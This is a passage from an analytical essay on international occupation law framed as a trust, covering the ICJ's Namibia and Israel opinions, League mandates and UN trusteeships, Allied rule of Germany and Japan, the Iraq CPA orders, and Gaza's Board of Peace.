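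The duty to account is weaker still. An occupier must report evacuations and serious criminal charges to the Protecting Power, a neutral state that looks after one side's interests in a war, and it must let Red Cross delegates visit detainees. But states have appointed Protecting Powers only a handful of times since 1949. An occupier also has no general duty to publish what it collected in taxes or earned from public property. If Upland pumped oil for five years, Lowland's returning government might have to rely on Upland's own figures for the amount.

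No one can remove an occupier the way a court can remove a trustee. The UN Security Council can demand that an occupier leave, but five states can veto its resolutions. In September 2022, Russia vetoed one condemning its annexations in Ukraine. Michael Lynk, then the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territory, proposed a partial substitute for removal in a United Nations (2017) report. He argued that an occupation becomes illegal if the occupier annexes land, stays indefinitely, disregards the population's best interests or acts in bad faith. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE disagreed, arguing that no customary rule makes a lawfully created occupation illegal because of later violations of self-determination.

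The International Court of Justice largely agreed with Lynk in 2024. It held that Israel had abused its position as an occupier, that its continued presence was therefore unlawful, and that it had to leave as rapidly as possible. Israel stayed, and the Court could not transfer control of the territory itself, as a domestic court can when it dismisses a private trustee and transfers the property to a new one in the same order.

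### When the government and the residents disagree

In *Occupation and Territorial Administration*, Benvenisti (2015) calls an occupier's authority "inherently suspect" because of a three-way conflict of interest. Upland wants its troops safe and perhaps wants the port. Lowland's government wants the province back unchanged. The residents want to live decently in the meantime and may dislike both governments. Benvenisti thinks writers call the occupier a trustee mainly to stress how delicate its duties to others are. He sees occupation as a test of whether a legal system can expect one sovereign to act as "a trustee of strangers".

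Early occupation law, as the ICRC explains, mainly protected the ousted government, so the beneficiary of the trust was fairly clear. Lawyers have since come to see peoples rather than rulers as the source of sovereignty. On this view, the ousted government is only a representative of the people.

This doesn't settle what the occupier should do when the residents and their government disagree. Suppose schools in the coastal province teach only in Lowland's majority language, but most residents speak another language and ask Upland to change this. Lowland's government objects from the capital because it fears the change will encourage the province to secede, so Upland cannot be loyal to both.

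Trust law has long dealt with a similar problem. A will may give a widow the income from a farm for life and leave the farm to the children after her death. She wants as much income as possible now, and they want the soil kept healthy. The trustee has to be fair to both, so she gets the income and they get the farm intact. On this model, the residents have the stronger claim on matters of daily life, and the returning state on anything permanent. Upland could allow extra classes in the local language, but it should not abolish the existing curriculum or grant the province autonomy.

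An occupier has a strong reason to exaggerate such disagreements, since it can then present its own plans as the will of the people. Russia held referendums in occupied Ukraine in 2022 and claimed that the residents had voted to join it. A vote held under the armed control of a party with a stake in the result is poor evidence of what people want, so the residents' reported wishes should never be enough to justify a permanent change while the occupier is in control. Upland also has no court to ask for directions, as a private trustee can do when unsure what is fair.

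The trust comparison can also widen an occupier's powers. Allan Gerson's 1973 article on the West Bank proposed the status of "trustee occupant". Jordan had annexed the territory in 1950, but few states recognised the annexation, so Gerson thought there was no rightful government whose laws Israel had to preserve. A trustee with only the inhabitants to consider could change more than an ordinary occupier could, as long as the changes were for their benefit, but the occupier would decide what benefited them.

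### Public power as a trust

In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, Evan Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle (2009) offer a more ambitious theory that does not rest on an analogy with private trusts. They argue that human rights arise from a fiduciary relationship, in which someone holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person. They think every state owes this duty to everyone subject to its power, citizens and foreigners alike, because it has taken on powers that those people cannot resist.

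They developed the theory in a 2016 book. *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, William & Mary Law School's summary of the book, describes states as trustees for both their own nationals and foreigners under their jurisdiction. Under the book's test, an act of power is legitimate if one can understand it as done in the name of, or on behalf of, the people subject to it. A state could require health warnings on cigarette packets on behalf of the smokers it inconveniences, but it could not torture someone on that person's behalf.

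The theory draws on Kant's idea that nobody may use a person merely as a means, and on the principle of non-domination, under which holding arbitrary power over people is wrong even if the holder never abuses it. Together they explain why Upland owes duties to residents because it controls them and they cannot escape its control, even though they never agreed to its rule and it never agreed to serve them.

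The theory is harder to square with an occupier's security powers. If Upland interns a young man to protect its soldiers, it seems strained to say that Upland is acting on his behalf. Criddle and Fox-Decent could reply that governments also detain dangerous citizens, and that even those citizens benefit from a fair system of public order. That reply works for a man who bombs markets, but less well for one who attacks only enemy troops in his own country, particularly if those troops have no right to be there. Either some of the powers in the Geneva Convention lack a fiduciary justification, or the theory has to treat the occupier's own safety as a public good for the people it occupies.

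Non-domination also sets a higher standard than occupation law. An occupier that treated people kindly but answered to nobody would still dominate them, so the theory requires outside supervision as well as good behaviour. In principle, the theory applies most strongly to a state with overwhelming power, such as one with a decisive lead in AI, but it cannot provide a supervisor for that state.

Courts have used the language of trusts more freely about territories under international supervision than about occupied ones. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) repeated the Court's earlier view that an administering state's rights were "mere tools given to enable it to fulfil its obligations". In its recent opinions on Israel, the Court has applied the same idea without the supervising institutions, requiring an occupier to govern for the population's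 benefit. Lynk's United Nations report goes further and calls supervised and occupied territories "different branches of the same tree". The comparison is useful because supervised territories had several elements of a trust that occupation law lacks.

### Trusteeships with a supervisor

After the First World War, the victors held Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces. South Africa, Australia and New Zealand wanted to annex the colonies they had captured, but President Woodrow Wilson objected. The compromise was the mandate, under which a state, called the mandatory, governed a territory on behalf of the new League of Nations. Article 22 of the League's Covenant called the well-being of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilisation" and required guarantees that mandatories would carry out this trust.

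Each mandatory had to send the League's Council an annual report. The Permanent Mandates Commission, a body of experts, examined the reports and advised the Council. From 1923, inhabitants could also petition the League, but they had to do so through the government they were complaining about. The Commission never visited the territories, so it depended heavily on what the mandatories told it.

The results of the mandates varied. Iraq became independent in 1932, though Britain kept air bases there. Syria, Lebanon and Transjordan followed in the 1940s, and the mandate for Palestine ended in war in 1948. Japan left the League in the 1930s but kept its Pacific islands, where it later built military bases in breach of its mandate.

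In 1946 the United Nations invited the states that still held League of Nations mandates to place their territories under a stricter trusteeship system. All except South Africa did so or offered the territories independence. The new Trusteeship Council had equal numbers of states that administered trust territories and states that did not. It sent each administering state a detailed questionnaire, received petitions directly, heard petitioners in person and sent missions to the territories, usually every three years.

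Visiting missions gave the Council information that a government might prefer to leave out. In 1954 a mission to British-administered Tanganyika suggested that the territory could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain rejected any timetable. The nationalist leader Julius Nyerere travelled to New York in 1955 to put his party's case to the Council, and Tanganyika became independent in 1961.

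The system eventually covered eleven territories:

| Trust territory | Administered by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | Britain | Joined Ghana, 1957 |
| French Cameroons | France | Cameroon, 1960 |
| French Togoland | France | Togo, 1960 |
| Somaliland | Italy | Part of Somalia, 1960 |
| British Cameroons | Britain | Divided between Nigeria and Cameroon, 1961 |
| Tanganyika | Britain | Independent, 1961; now part of Tanzania |
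| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | Rwanda and Burundi, 1962 |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | Independent, 1962 |
| Nauru | Australia, with Britain and New Zealand | Independent, 1968 |
| New Guinea | Australia | Part of Papua New Guinea, 1975 |
| Pacific Islands | United States | Marshall Islands and Micronesia, 1986; Palau, 1994; the Northern Marianas stayed with the United States |

All eleven territories left trusteeship, eight of them by the end of 1962. The general collapse of European empires explains most of this record, since many ordinary colonies became independent at about the same time. Britain left Uganda and Kenya, which had no trusteeship agreements, in 1962 and 1963, within two years of leaving the trust territory of Tanganyika. Supervision may still have brought some dates forward.

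Somaliland is better evidence that the rules themselves mattered. Its 1950 trusteeship agreement set independence for ten years later, and Italy met the deadline. No other trust territory started with a date for independence. But Italy had lost the war and its colonies, and received the territory only on these terms, so it was easier to bind than most trustees.

The United States governed the Pacific Islands it had captured from Japan under a special "strategic" trusteeship, overseen by the Security Council, where it had a veto. Between 1946 and 1958 it exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, nearly all of them after the trusteeship began in 1947. Fallout from a test in March 1954 made islanders ill, and Marshallese leaders used their right to petition the UN, asking it to stop the tests or at least make them safer. The Trusteeship Council heard the petition and recommended precautions,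 but the United States still put its military interests first and continued testing for four more years.

### Namibia from mandate to independence

South African troops captured German South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1915. Under the mandate of 1920, South Africa could govern the territory under its own laws, almost as a province, but had to promote the inhabitants' well-being and report to the League each year. In 1922 its forces used aircraft against the Bondelswarts, a Nama community that had resisted a dog tax, and killed about a hundred people. The Mandates Commission criticised the operation, but South Africa kept its mandate.

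In 1946, as the League of Nations dissolved, South Africa promised to keep administering South West Africa according to the mandate. Later that year it asked the UN General Assembly to approve the territory's incorporation into South Africa. The Assembly refused and recommended a trusteeship agreement instead. South Africa dropped its plan for formal incorporation but would not sign an agreement, and in 1949 it stopped sending reports, citing the interests of "efficient administration".

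The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and in 1950 the Court held that the mandate had survived the League and that the Assembly had inherited the League's supervisory role. South Africa did not have to accept the trusteeship system, but it had to report, and it could not change the territory's status on its own. The Court pointed out that South Africa's authority rested on the mandate, so it could not keep the authority and deny the duties. A UN committee then offered supervision no stricter than the League's, and South Africa rejected that too.

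The 1950 opinion was not binding, so in 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa for a binding judgment. They argued, among other things, that apartheid violated the mandate. In 1962 the Court decided by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case. In July 1966, with the judges evenly split, its president used his casting vote to dismiss the case. The Court held that the two states had no legal right of their own in how South Africa ran the mandate, which was a matter for the League's political bodies. The inhabitants, for whom South Africa held the territory in trust, could not sue either, because only states can bring cases before the Court.

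In October 1966 the General Assembly terminated the mandate by 114 votes to 2. It created a council to administer the territory, but South Africa refused to let the council in. A United Nations study of the Charter's trusteeship rules treats the UN itself as Namibia's administering authority from then on, but the UN had no control there. In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and asked the Court what the legal consequences were.

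South Africa argued that nobody had the power to revoke a mandate. Wilson's draft of the Covenant had given inhabitants a right to ask the League for a different mandatory, but the final text left this out. In 1971 the International Court of Justice replied that a party can normally end an agreement after a serious breach, even if the text does not say so, and that it does not need the wrongdoer's consent. The court also cited a 1918 plan by Jan Smuts, later South Africa's prime minister, under which the League could have taken a mandate away for "flagrant and prolonged abuse", although Smuts had other territories in mind.

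South Africa also claimed a right to govern on the grounds of conquest and long occupation, and because its rule benefited the inhabitants and they wanted it. It offered to hold a plebiscite, supervised jointly with the Court, on whether the inhabitants wanted South African or UN administration. The Court declined because it had found that the UN had validly ended the mandate, so it did not need to ask whether the inhabitants would have preferred to keep it.

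South Africa wanted to present evidence that it had applied apartheid in good faith for the population's welfare. The Court held that its intentions were irrelevant, because public laws that denied people fundamental rights on grounds of race violated the UN Charter on their face. The trust case *Keech v Sandford* rests on similar reasoning. A supervisor can check what a powerful trustee did, but can rarely prove that it had a bad motive.

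The Court held by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to withdraw immediately, and by eleven to four that UN members must not recognise or support its rule. It made an exception for acts such as registering births and marriages, since ignoring these would harm Namibians. It also acknowledged that declaring a situation illegal does not by itself end it, and South Africa stayed for nearly nineteen more years.

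The main independence movement, SWAPO, had begun fighting in August 1966, weeks after the Court dismissed Ethiopia and Liberia's case. When Angola became independent in 1975, SWAPO gained bases across the border, and South Africa was drawn into Angola's civil war, where it fought Cuban troops. In 1978 the Security Council approved a plan for a ceasefire and UN-supervised elections. South Africa accepted the plan in principle but delayed for a decade. From 1981 the United States supported South Africa's demand that Cuban troops leave Angola first. This diplomacy delayed Namibian independence, though it later helped to bring it about.

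By 1988 the war had become much harder for South Africa to sustain. A UN arms embargo made it hard to replace lost aircraft, foreign banks had cut off new loans in 1985, and Cuban forces had advanced close to the Namibian border. The Soviet Union also wanted to reduce its commitments in Africa. In December, South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed agreements that linked Cuban withdrawal to the UN plan. SWAPO won the elections of November 1989, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

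Law influenced Namibia's status more than the date of its independence. South Africa dropped its plan to formally incorporate the territory after the Assembly refused, and never annexed it, although it told the Court in 1971 that no legal rule prevented it from doing so. The legal process also gave Namibians an argument against South African rule. Lutheran church leaders cited the 1971 opinion in an open letter, and contract workers held a large strike later that year. By the time South Africa agreed to leave, Namibia was already a recognised territory, with a role for the UN and an agreed method of choosing a government.

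War, sanctions and debt, rather than the legal findings, were the main pressures on South Africa to leave Namibia, and the 1988 negotiations gave it a way to leave that it could defend at home. Foreign pressure might have been weaker without the findings, which gave other governments a common position, but it is hard to say by how much. Outsiders could also put pressure on South Africa because it was a middling power that needed foreign banks, oil and aircraft.

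### Who decides when a people is ready

Critics of trusteeship object to the relationship itself, even when the trustee behaves well. Article 22 of the Covenant applied to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" and entrusted their tutelage to "advanced nations". William Bain argues in *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003) that trusteeship treats a people like children, because someone else decides what is good for them and when they have grown up. On his view, even benevolent trusteeship denies that the two peoples are equals.

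Ralph Wilde's *International Territorial Administration* (2008) finds the same assumptions in more recent projects, such as the UN's government of East Timor from 1999 to 2002. Critics have made a similar complaint about the Board of Peace, the body set up to oversee Gaza after the 2025 ceasefire. In 1960, the General Assembly had already rejected a readiness test for independence, declaring that lack of political, economic or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying it.

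The objection is strong when applied to the mandates. South Africa told the Assembly in 1966 that it ruled by right of conquest and still governed "as a sacred trust", so it could use the idea of trusteeship to make staying sound respectable.

Occupation, however, can be a trust without tutelage. The brother in the earlier example looks after the house because his niece is a child, but people also hold property in trust for competent adults who are away or cannot reach it. Lowland's people governed themselves until Upland's army arrived. Upland has duties to them because it displaced their government, not because of any defect in the residents. Those duties can end with the war or through a peace agreement, without anyone judging the residents' maturity.

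Subject peoples also used the language of trust. Herero leaders in South West Africa asked Michael Scott, an English clergyman, to take their petitions to the UN, where he spoke against South African rule in 1949. Nyerere could appear in New York only because Tanganyika was a trust territory, and a nationalist from neighbouring Kenya had no equivalent right to be heard. These procedures gave people more ways to complain about rulers they would have faced anyway, even if, as Bain could fairly answer, they wanted independence and used whatever procedure was available.

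Readiness tests can return even in rules meant to restrain occupiers. Lynk's United Nations report says that an occupier must return territory as soon as reasonably possible, but allows it time to restore or create "governing institutions and a functioning economy". Upland could cite corrupt courts or a weak currency to stay for years. An occupier could even cite damage it had done to those institutions as a reason to remain. If such conditions have any place, an outside body should decide whether the province has met them, and the occupier should have to leave on a fixed date unless that body agrees to an extension.

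## Remaking a defeated country

Occupation law requires a victor to leave local laws and institutions mostly unchanged until the old government returns. In 1945 the Allies did not intend to return Germany to the Nazis or keep Nazi law in force. One legal basis for departing from occupation law was *debellatio*, the complete defeat of a state, which Heffter had treated a century earlier as an exception to the ordinary rules.

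### Germany in 1945

The German armed forces surrendered unconditionally on 7–8 May 1945. Hitler's successor, Admiral Karl Dönitz, led a government of sorts in the northern town of Flensburg until British troops arrested him and his ministers on 23 May. The Allied Powers' *Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany and the Assumption of Supreme Authority* (1945), issued on 5 June, stated that Germany had no central government able to keep order or meet the victors' demands. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France therefore assumed "supreme authority", including the powers of every state and local government. They were not annexing Germany, and would settle its borders and status later.

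They used this authority in ways no ordinary occupier could. They abolished Prussia, which had covered more than half of pre-war Germany, and dismantled factories as reparations. They left the land east of the rivers Oder and Neisse under Polish and Soviet administration, and the new authorities expelled most of the Germans who had not already fled.

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had emigrated to the United States, gave the boldest legal defence of these powers. He argued that a state cannot exist without a government, and that the Allies had abolished Germany's. Belligerent occupation requires an enemy state whose government the occupier still recognises, even if that government is in exile or imprisoned by the occupier. The occupier must also be willing to make peace with that government and return at least part of the territory. After May 1945, no German government met these conditions.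 Kelsen concluded that the German state had ended, that the four powers jointly held sovereignty over its land, and that the Hague limits no longer applied because they protect an absent sovereign.

The Allies' conduct does not fit this theory well. In 1946 a German named Kuechenmeister, whom Britain had interned, asked an English court to release him, arguing that Germany no longer existed as a state and so could not be at war with Britain. The Foreign Office certified that Germany still existed and that the war had not formally ended, and the Court of Appeal upheld his detention. Britain did not end the state of war until 1951.

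Kelsen's first step is also doubtful, because states often survive for a time without a working government, as Somalia did after 1991. In 1973 West Germany's Constitutional Court held that the German state had survived the collapse of 1945, although it had been unable to act, and that the Federal Republic was a continuation of it.

A more practical objection is that the Allies had themselves removed the government whose absence supposedly freed them from the rules. If removing a government were enough, any occupier could escape its duties by arresting the last ministers, and victors would have a legal incentive to destroy more of the enemy's state than they needed to.

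The British lawyer Robert Jennings defended the Allies without claiming that the German state had ceased to exist. He argued in 1946 that the Hague rules were written for occupation during a war, to keep the occupier from prejudging the result or using the inhabitants against their own side. In his view, neither concern remained once Germany had lost completely. This is a better argument than Kelsen's, but it overlooks that people can need protection from a victor as much after the fighting as during it.

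Nazi defendants at Nuremberg had also used the doctrine, claiming that the Hague rules had not bound Germany in the countries it had overrun. Dinstein quotes the tribunal's reply that the doctrine never applied "so long as there was an army in the field" trying to free those countries. A later American tribunal, in a record published by the Mazal Library, cited authorities who thought the Hague rules had bound the Allies in Germany until 7 May 1945, when its defeat "drastically changed" the legal character of the occupation. The two positions are consistent, because occupied Poland still had allies fighting to free it and Germany did not. But together they mean that a people loses the protection of the Hague rules once nobody is left to fight for it.

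The Allies did not need *debellatio* for their most defensible reforms. General Eisenhower's command issued a law repealing the main Nazi statutes in September 1944, when his troops had just crossed the German border and were plainly ordinary occupiers. An occupier could already suspend laws that threatened its security, and the Fourth Geneva Convention later extended this power to laws that prevented it from treating civilians properly. The doctrine was useful mainly for changes such as redrawing borders, where a victor most needs limits.

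Most lawyers now reject the view that an occupation ends when the occupied state collapses completely. The UN Charter ended conquest as a way to acquire territory, and the right of self-determination places sovereignty in a people, who remain after their government has gone. The Fourth Geneva Convention expressly covers the occupation of an entire country. Zemach, in *Can Occupation Resulting from a War of Self-Defense Become Illegal?*, quotes Benvenisti's view that foreign military control "can never bring about by itself a valid transfer of sovereignty". Dinstein still thinks that total collapse ends the occupation, though he warns against rushing to conclude that a state has disappeared.

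A few writers tried to revive the doctrine for Iraq. Patterson's *Who's Got the Title?* (2006) claimed that the 2003 invasion had "silently effected debellatio", and WashU's *U.S. rules Iraq under international law doctrine of 'debellatio'* reports a similar view from the political scientist Victor Le Vine. The Security Council had already taken the opposite position in May 2003, when it reaffirmed Iraq's sovereignty and described the United States and Britain as occupying powers.

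### Japan's surrender on terms

The Allies set out their terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945. Japan would lose its empire, disarm, hand over war criminals and remove obstacles to democracy. The Allies promised to withdraw once Japan had met these aims and had a peaceful government based on "the freely expressed will of the Japanese people". Japan tried to add a condition protecting the emperor's powers. The Allies replied that the emperor and the government would be subject to an Allied commander, and Japan accepted.

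There was soon a dispute over whether this was a bargain. In September the US government told General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied commander, that Japan had surrendered unconditionally and that its relations with the Allies did not rest on a contract. In practice, he governed through the emperor, the cabinet and the civil service. Even the new constitution, which about two dozen of his staff drafted in little more than a week in February 1946, went through Japanese institutions. The cabinet presented a revised version as its own, and parliament debated and passed it.

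The terms gave the Allies a legal basis for reform that did not depend on declaring that the Japanese state had ceased to exist. Japan accepted them after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, so its consent was hardly free. But the Allies were fighting an aggressor, and even the later Vienna Convention voids only treaties obtained by unlawful force. The terms also gave the Japanese a promise they could cite, which the Germans lacked in 1945 because the Berlin declaration reserved every future decision for the victors. The promise was weak, though, because the Allies decided when Japan had met the conditions. The occupation formally ended in April 1952, but American forces stayed in Japan under a security treaty, and the United States governed Okinawa for another twenty years.

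### Iraq in 2003 and 2004

The British scholar Adam Roberts gave the standard account of *transformative occupation* in 2006. He used the term for occupations whose stated purpose is to change a state that has failed or lived under tyranny. Such an occupier soon comes into conflict with the law of occupation. In a passage that Zemach quotes, Roberts wrote that the rules are based on the assumption that "any alteration of the existing order in occupied territory should be minimal", because the occupier is there only temporarily.

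Roberts thought that human rights treaties could justify some changes, but for larger ones he favored a Security Council mandate for the particular country. Such a mandate is safer than a general right to transform occupied countries, which every occupier would claim, but the Council has to specify clearly what it permits.

Iraq was the main test. American forces took Baghdad in April 2003. In May the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), under the American diplomat Paul Bremer, claimed all executive, legislative and judicial power in the country. It kept existing Iraqi law in force except where it decided otherwise, and then issued 100 numbered orders in about thirteen months. Some of the most important were:

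| Order | What it changed | Case under Article 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 2003) | Removed senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs | Good for security chiefs, poor for teachers |
| 2 (May 2003) | Dissolved the army, defence ministry and intelligence services | Good as disarmament, but harmful to public order |
| 7 (June 2003) | Banned torture and suspended the death penalty | Good |
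| 37 (September 2003) | Capped income and company taxes at 15 per cent from 2004 | Poor |
| 39 (September 2003) | Opened most of the economy to full foreign ownership | Poor |
| 17 (revised June 2004) | Kept foreign troops and many contractors immune from Iraqi courts | Good for troops during the occupation, poor for contractors after it |

Orders 1 and 2 had a plausible security purpose, because the party and the army had kept Saddam Hussein in power. But Order 1 applied to whole ranks of the party with limited exceptions, and many people had joined to keep their jobs. Order 2 left several hundred thousand men with military training unemployed, and the CPA agreed to pay many of them stipends only after protests. Many accounts of the insurgency blame Order 2. An occupier may disarm its enemy, but Article 43 also requires it to try to restore order.

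Order 39 is the hardest to defend. Iraqi law had reserved most investment for Iraqis and other Arabs. The order let foreigners own all of an Iraqi company and send their profits abroad at once, but they could not buy land or own oil in the ground. Its preamble cited a UN report on Iraq's move to a market economy. Iraq needed investment, but it did not need this law before an elected government could choose one. Investors would also gain rights that such a government would find costly to remove. Violence kept most investors away, so the order had less practical effect than its critics feared.

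In March 2003 the British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised Tony Blair that imposing major structural economic reforms would be unlawful without further authority from the Security Council. The question is therefore whether the Council gave that authority.

Resolution 1483, of 22 May 2003, asked the occupiers to promote the welfare of Iraqis and help create conditions in which they could "freely determine their own political future". It lifted most sanctions and placed Iraq's oil revenue in a fund that the CPA controlled, subject to an international audit board. It mentioned economic reconstruction and legal reform, but as areas in which a UN representative was to help Iraqis in coordination with the CPA. It also called on everyone concerned to obey the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions, and it did not retroactively approve the invasion.

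The Council could have released the occupiers from parts of those treaties, because under Article 103 of the Charter states' duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under other treaties. But such a release is hard to infer from a resolution that requires the occupiers to obey those treaties. The resolution gives good support for preparing elections or reforming the courts, but little for introducing a flat tax.

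Resolution 1546, of 8 June 2004, endorsed an Iraqi interim government and declared that the occupation would end by 30 June. It authorised a multinational force to stay at that government's request and set a timetable for elections. But the Council told the interim government not to take decisions that would bind Iraq beyond the government's short term, a limit it had not expressly placed on the CPA. The resolution neither endorsed the CPA's orders nor mentioned the interim constitution, which Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's leading Shia cleric, had opposed. That constitution nevertheless kept the orders in force until Iraqi legislators changed them, so Order 39 outlived the occupation without clear approval from the Council.

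The CPA handed over power on 28 June, but more than 130,000 American troops remained. Whether a country is occupied is a question of fact, and the new government's invitation to the troops was suspect because the occupiers had helped choose that government. The Security Council's endorsement made the government more credible, and few states continued to treat Iraq as occupied. But a resolution could not by itself have ended the occupation if American commanders had kept overruling Iraqi ministers.

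### Whether outsiders can found a constitution

The case for transformation is that restoring a murderous regime's laws would be wrong. No one should have to enforce a race law just because it was in force when the army arrived. The conservationist principle also came from a period when European states had broadly similar civil laws, and a change of ruler might leave daily life much as it was. In Iraq, the state and the ruling party had become hard to separate. Whoever reopened the courts had to decide which of Saddam's judges to keep, and could not do so neutrally.

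Much of this argument supports only the removal of bad laws, which the Geneva Convention already largely allows. Founding a new political order is harder to justify. In articles of 2005 and 2010, the legal scholar Nehal Bhuta compared the transformative occupier to what the German jurist Carl Schmitt called a sovereign dictator, who sets aside the old constitution to create the conditions for a new one. Such a ruler claims to act for a people who have not yet authorised anyone. The occupier decides who may take part and when to vote, so the people's later approval cannot fully justify the choices that shaped it. For Bhuta, a new order becomes legitimate only if it takes hold, and no legal rule can guarantee that in advance.

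Iraq's constitution provides some evidence for this view. In June 2003 Sistani ruled that the occupiers had no right to appoint its drafters, which eventually forced the CPA to accept elections first. Most Sunni Arabs stayed away from those elections in January 2005 and had little influence on the draft. Andrew Arato, a political theorist who studied the process, criticised both their exclusion and American pressure to finish quickly.

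In the referendum that October, about 79 per cent of voters approved the constitution. Under a rule in the interim constitution, the new one would have failed if two-thirds of the voters in any three provinces had rejected it. Two mainly Sunni provinces rejected it overwhelmingly, but in a third province, Nineveh, only about 55 per cent voted against it. A rule made during the occupation therefore determined how much opposition the new order could override, although Kurdish negotiators had wanted this provincial veto to protect themselves.

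Japan is the obvious counterexample, since its foreign-drafted constitution has never been amended. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 has also lasted, though German delegates wrote it, under conditions set by the Allies. Foreign involvement therefore does not prevent a constitution from lasting. Bhuta's account is consistent with both cases because it makes legitimacy depend on later success, but for the same reason, no such success can count as evidence against it. His argument works better as a warning to occupiers than as a prediction. A victor cannot justify taking the power to found a state by citing consent it only expects to receive.

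### Results of occupation and imposed regime change

The American political scientist David Edelstein compared the outcomes of occupations in *Occupational Hazards* (2008). He identified 26 cases since 1815 in which the occupier did not intend to keep the territory, and discussed four that were still under way, including Iraq, separately. He considered an occupation successful if it secured the occupier's interests at a reasonable cost. Only seven met this standard, most of them after the Second World War, including western Germany and Japan.

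Edelstein argues that remaking a country takes years, but a long occupation provokes resistance. People under occupation are more likely to tolerate it when they fear someone else more than the occupier. Many West Germans and Japanese feared the Soviet Union, so they had a reason to put up with American troops. Iraqis shared no comparable enemy.

The sample is small, and scholars could reasonably classify some of the cases differently. Germany and Japan also had educated populations and experienced civil servants, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the Soviet threat. More importantly, Edelstein measured what the occupier gained, so a peaceful border counts as a success even if the people behind it live under a dictator.

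In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined whether countries become more democratic after foreigners replace their governments. They used statistical methods to compare 70 twentieth-century cases with similar countries that had no such intervention. On average, imposed regime change did little for democracy. Replacing only the leader had almost no benefit. Building institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, helped only where conditions already favoured democracy, such as relative wealth, a fairly homogeneous population or past experience of representative government.

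The comparison is valuable because powerful states do not choose their targets at random, but it cannot rule out unmeasured differences. Few of the 70 interventions were serious attempts to build democratic institutions, and several of the best results followed the same world war. The sample also includes brief interventions and foreign-backed coups, so it is not a direct test of occupation.

Despite these limits, both studies suggest that Germany and Japan are poor guides to what a victor can expect elsewhere. Iraq in 2003 had been through twelve years of sanctions, and it had deep communal divisions and little experience of representative government. The findings weaken the claim that occupiers need wide powers because they will use them to create democracies, but they do not show that the CPA should have kept Saddam's torturers in their jobs.

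### Gaza's Board of Peace

After the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* endorsed President Trump's plan for a "deradicalized" and redeveloped Gaza. It welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, as a "transitional administration". The Board may set up bodies to govern Gaza, rebuild it and manage movement in and out. A committee of Palestinian technocrats is to run daily services under the Board's supervision. The resolution authorises an International Stabilization Force to use "all necessary measures" to demilitarise the territory.

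These powers last until 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts again. The Board is supposed to hand over to the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, once the Authority has "satisfactorily completed" a reform programme. The resolution does not specify who decides whether it has done so. Israel's army is to withdraw in stages as demilitarisation proceeds, except from a "security perimeter" that has no fixed end date. The only regular supervision is a request for a written report to the Council every six months.

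In *The Security Council as Architect?*, Southey (2025) compares this with the UN administrations of Kosovo and East Timor, which answered to the Secretary-General and the Security Council. The Board is not a UN body, and the resolution sets no criteria for membership and guarantees Palestinians no seat on it. East Timor's people had also voted for independence before the UN took over, whereas nobody consulted Gaza's people. The resolution is also weaker than the 2003 one on Iraq, in which the Council named the occupying powers and told them to obey the Hague and Geneva rules. The Gaza resolution names no occupying power and requires the Board only to act consistently with "relevant international legal principles", though it holds the stabilisation force to humanitarian law.

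According to *Board of Peace explained* (Sherman, 2026), the Board's charter, signed in January 2026, makes Trump chairman for life and gives him a veto, sole authority to invite members and the right to choose his successor. Governments can serve three-year terms without charge or pay $1 billion for a permanent seat. Israel is a member, so one party to the war helps oversee the settlement.

Two leaked drafts have added to the concern about accountability. Drop Site's *Leaked "Board of Peace" Resolution Outlines U.S.-Led Plan to Rule Over Gaza* (2026) describes a draft resolution that would let the Board's executive "enact new law, or modify or repeal prior" civil and criminal laws. The copy was unsigned, and it is unclear whether the Board adopted it. In June, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump's Gaza Board of Peace plans sweeping legal immunity framework* reported a draft that would protect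 the Board's members from arrest and legal proceedings in Gaza. If both drafts took effect, the Board could rewrite Gaza's laws, and Gaza's courts could not hear cases against its members.

Critics also object to the arrangement itself. Ralph Wilde extended his criticism of trusteeship to the resolution, telling Middle East Eye that it breaches the Palestinians' right to self-determination. Hassan (2026), in *The Board of Peace Plan for Gaza*, accuses the Board of planning "voluntary emigration" and land confiscation. Under the plan the Council endorsed, nobody will have to leave Gaza, and those who do leave may return. But it would be hard to call their departure voluntary if they left to avoid another winter in tents.

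Supporters of the resolution put more weight on the alternatives to it. JCFA's *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan* calls it a serious attempt to restructure Gaza's government and security, although it also describes the lines of authority and accountability as ambiguous. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. Southey notes that Sierra Leone and other critics on the Council voted in favour because they feared for the ceasefire.

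The Israeli presence remained an occupation after the Council approved it. Just Security argues that the resolution endorses that presence without authorising it, and that troops who stay without consent are still occupying the territory. This seems right, since the usual test for occupation is control. The same test means that the Board is not yet an occupier, because it controlled almost nothing on the ground in its first year.

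Money was one reason. KSAT's *A high-stakes test for Trump's Gaza ceasefire board as Hamas disarmament looms* (2026) reported that members had pledged $7 billion, against an estimated $70 billion needed for reconstruction. Progress also depended on two armed parties, Hamas and Israel. On 30 July 2026 Hamas and other Palestinian factions agreed to a road map for giving up their weapons and handing over government, but Israel rejected it. Nerozzi's *Board of Peace undeterred by Israel's rejection of peace plan* (2026) reported the Board's reply that it did not yet need Israel's acceptance, because the agreement was between itself and Hamas. The agreement did not need Israel's signature, but the plan linked disarmament to Israeli withdrawals, which only Israel could carry out.

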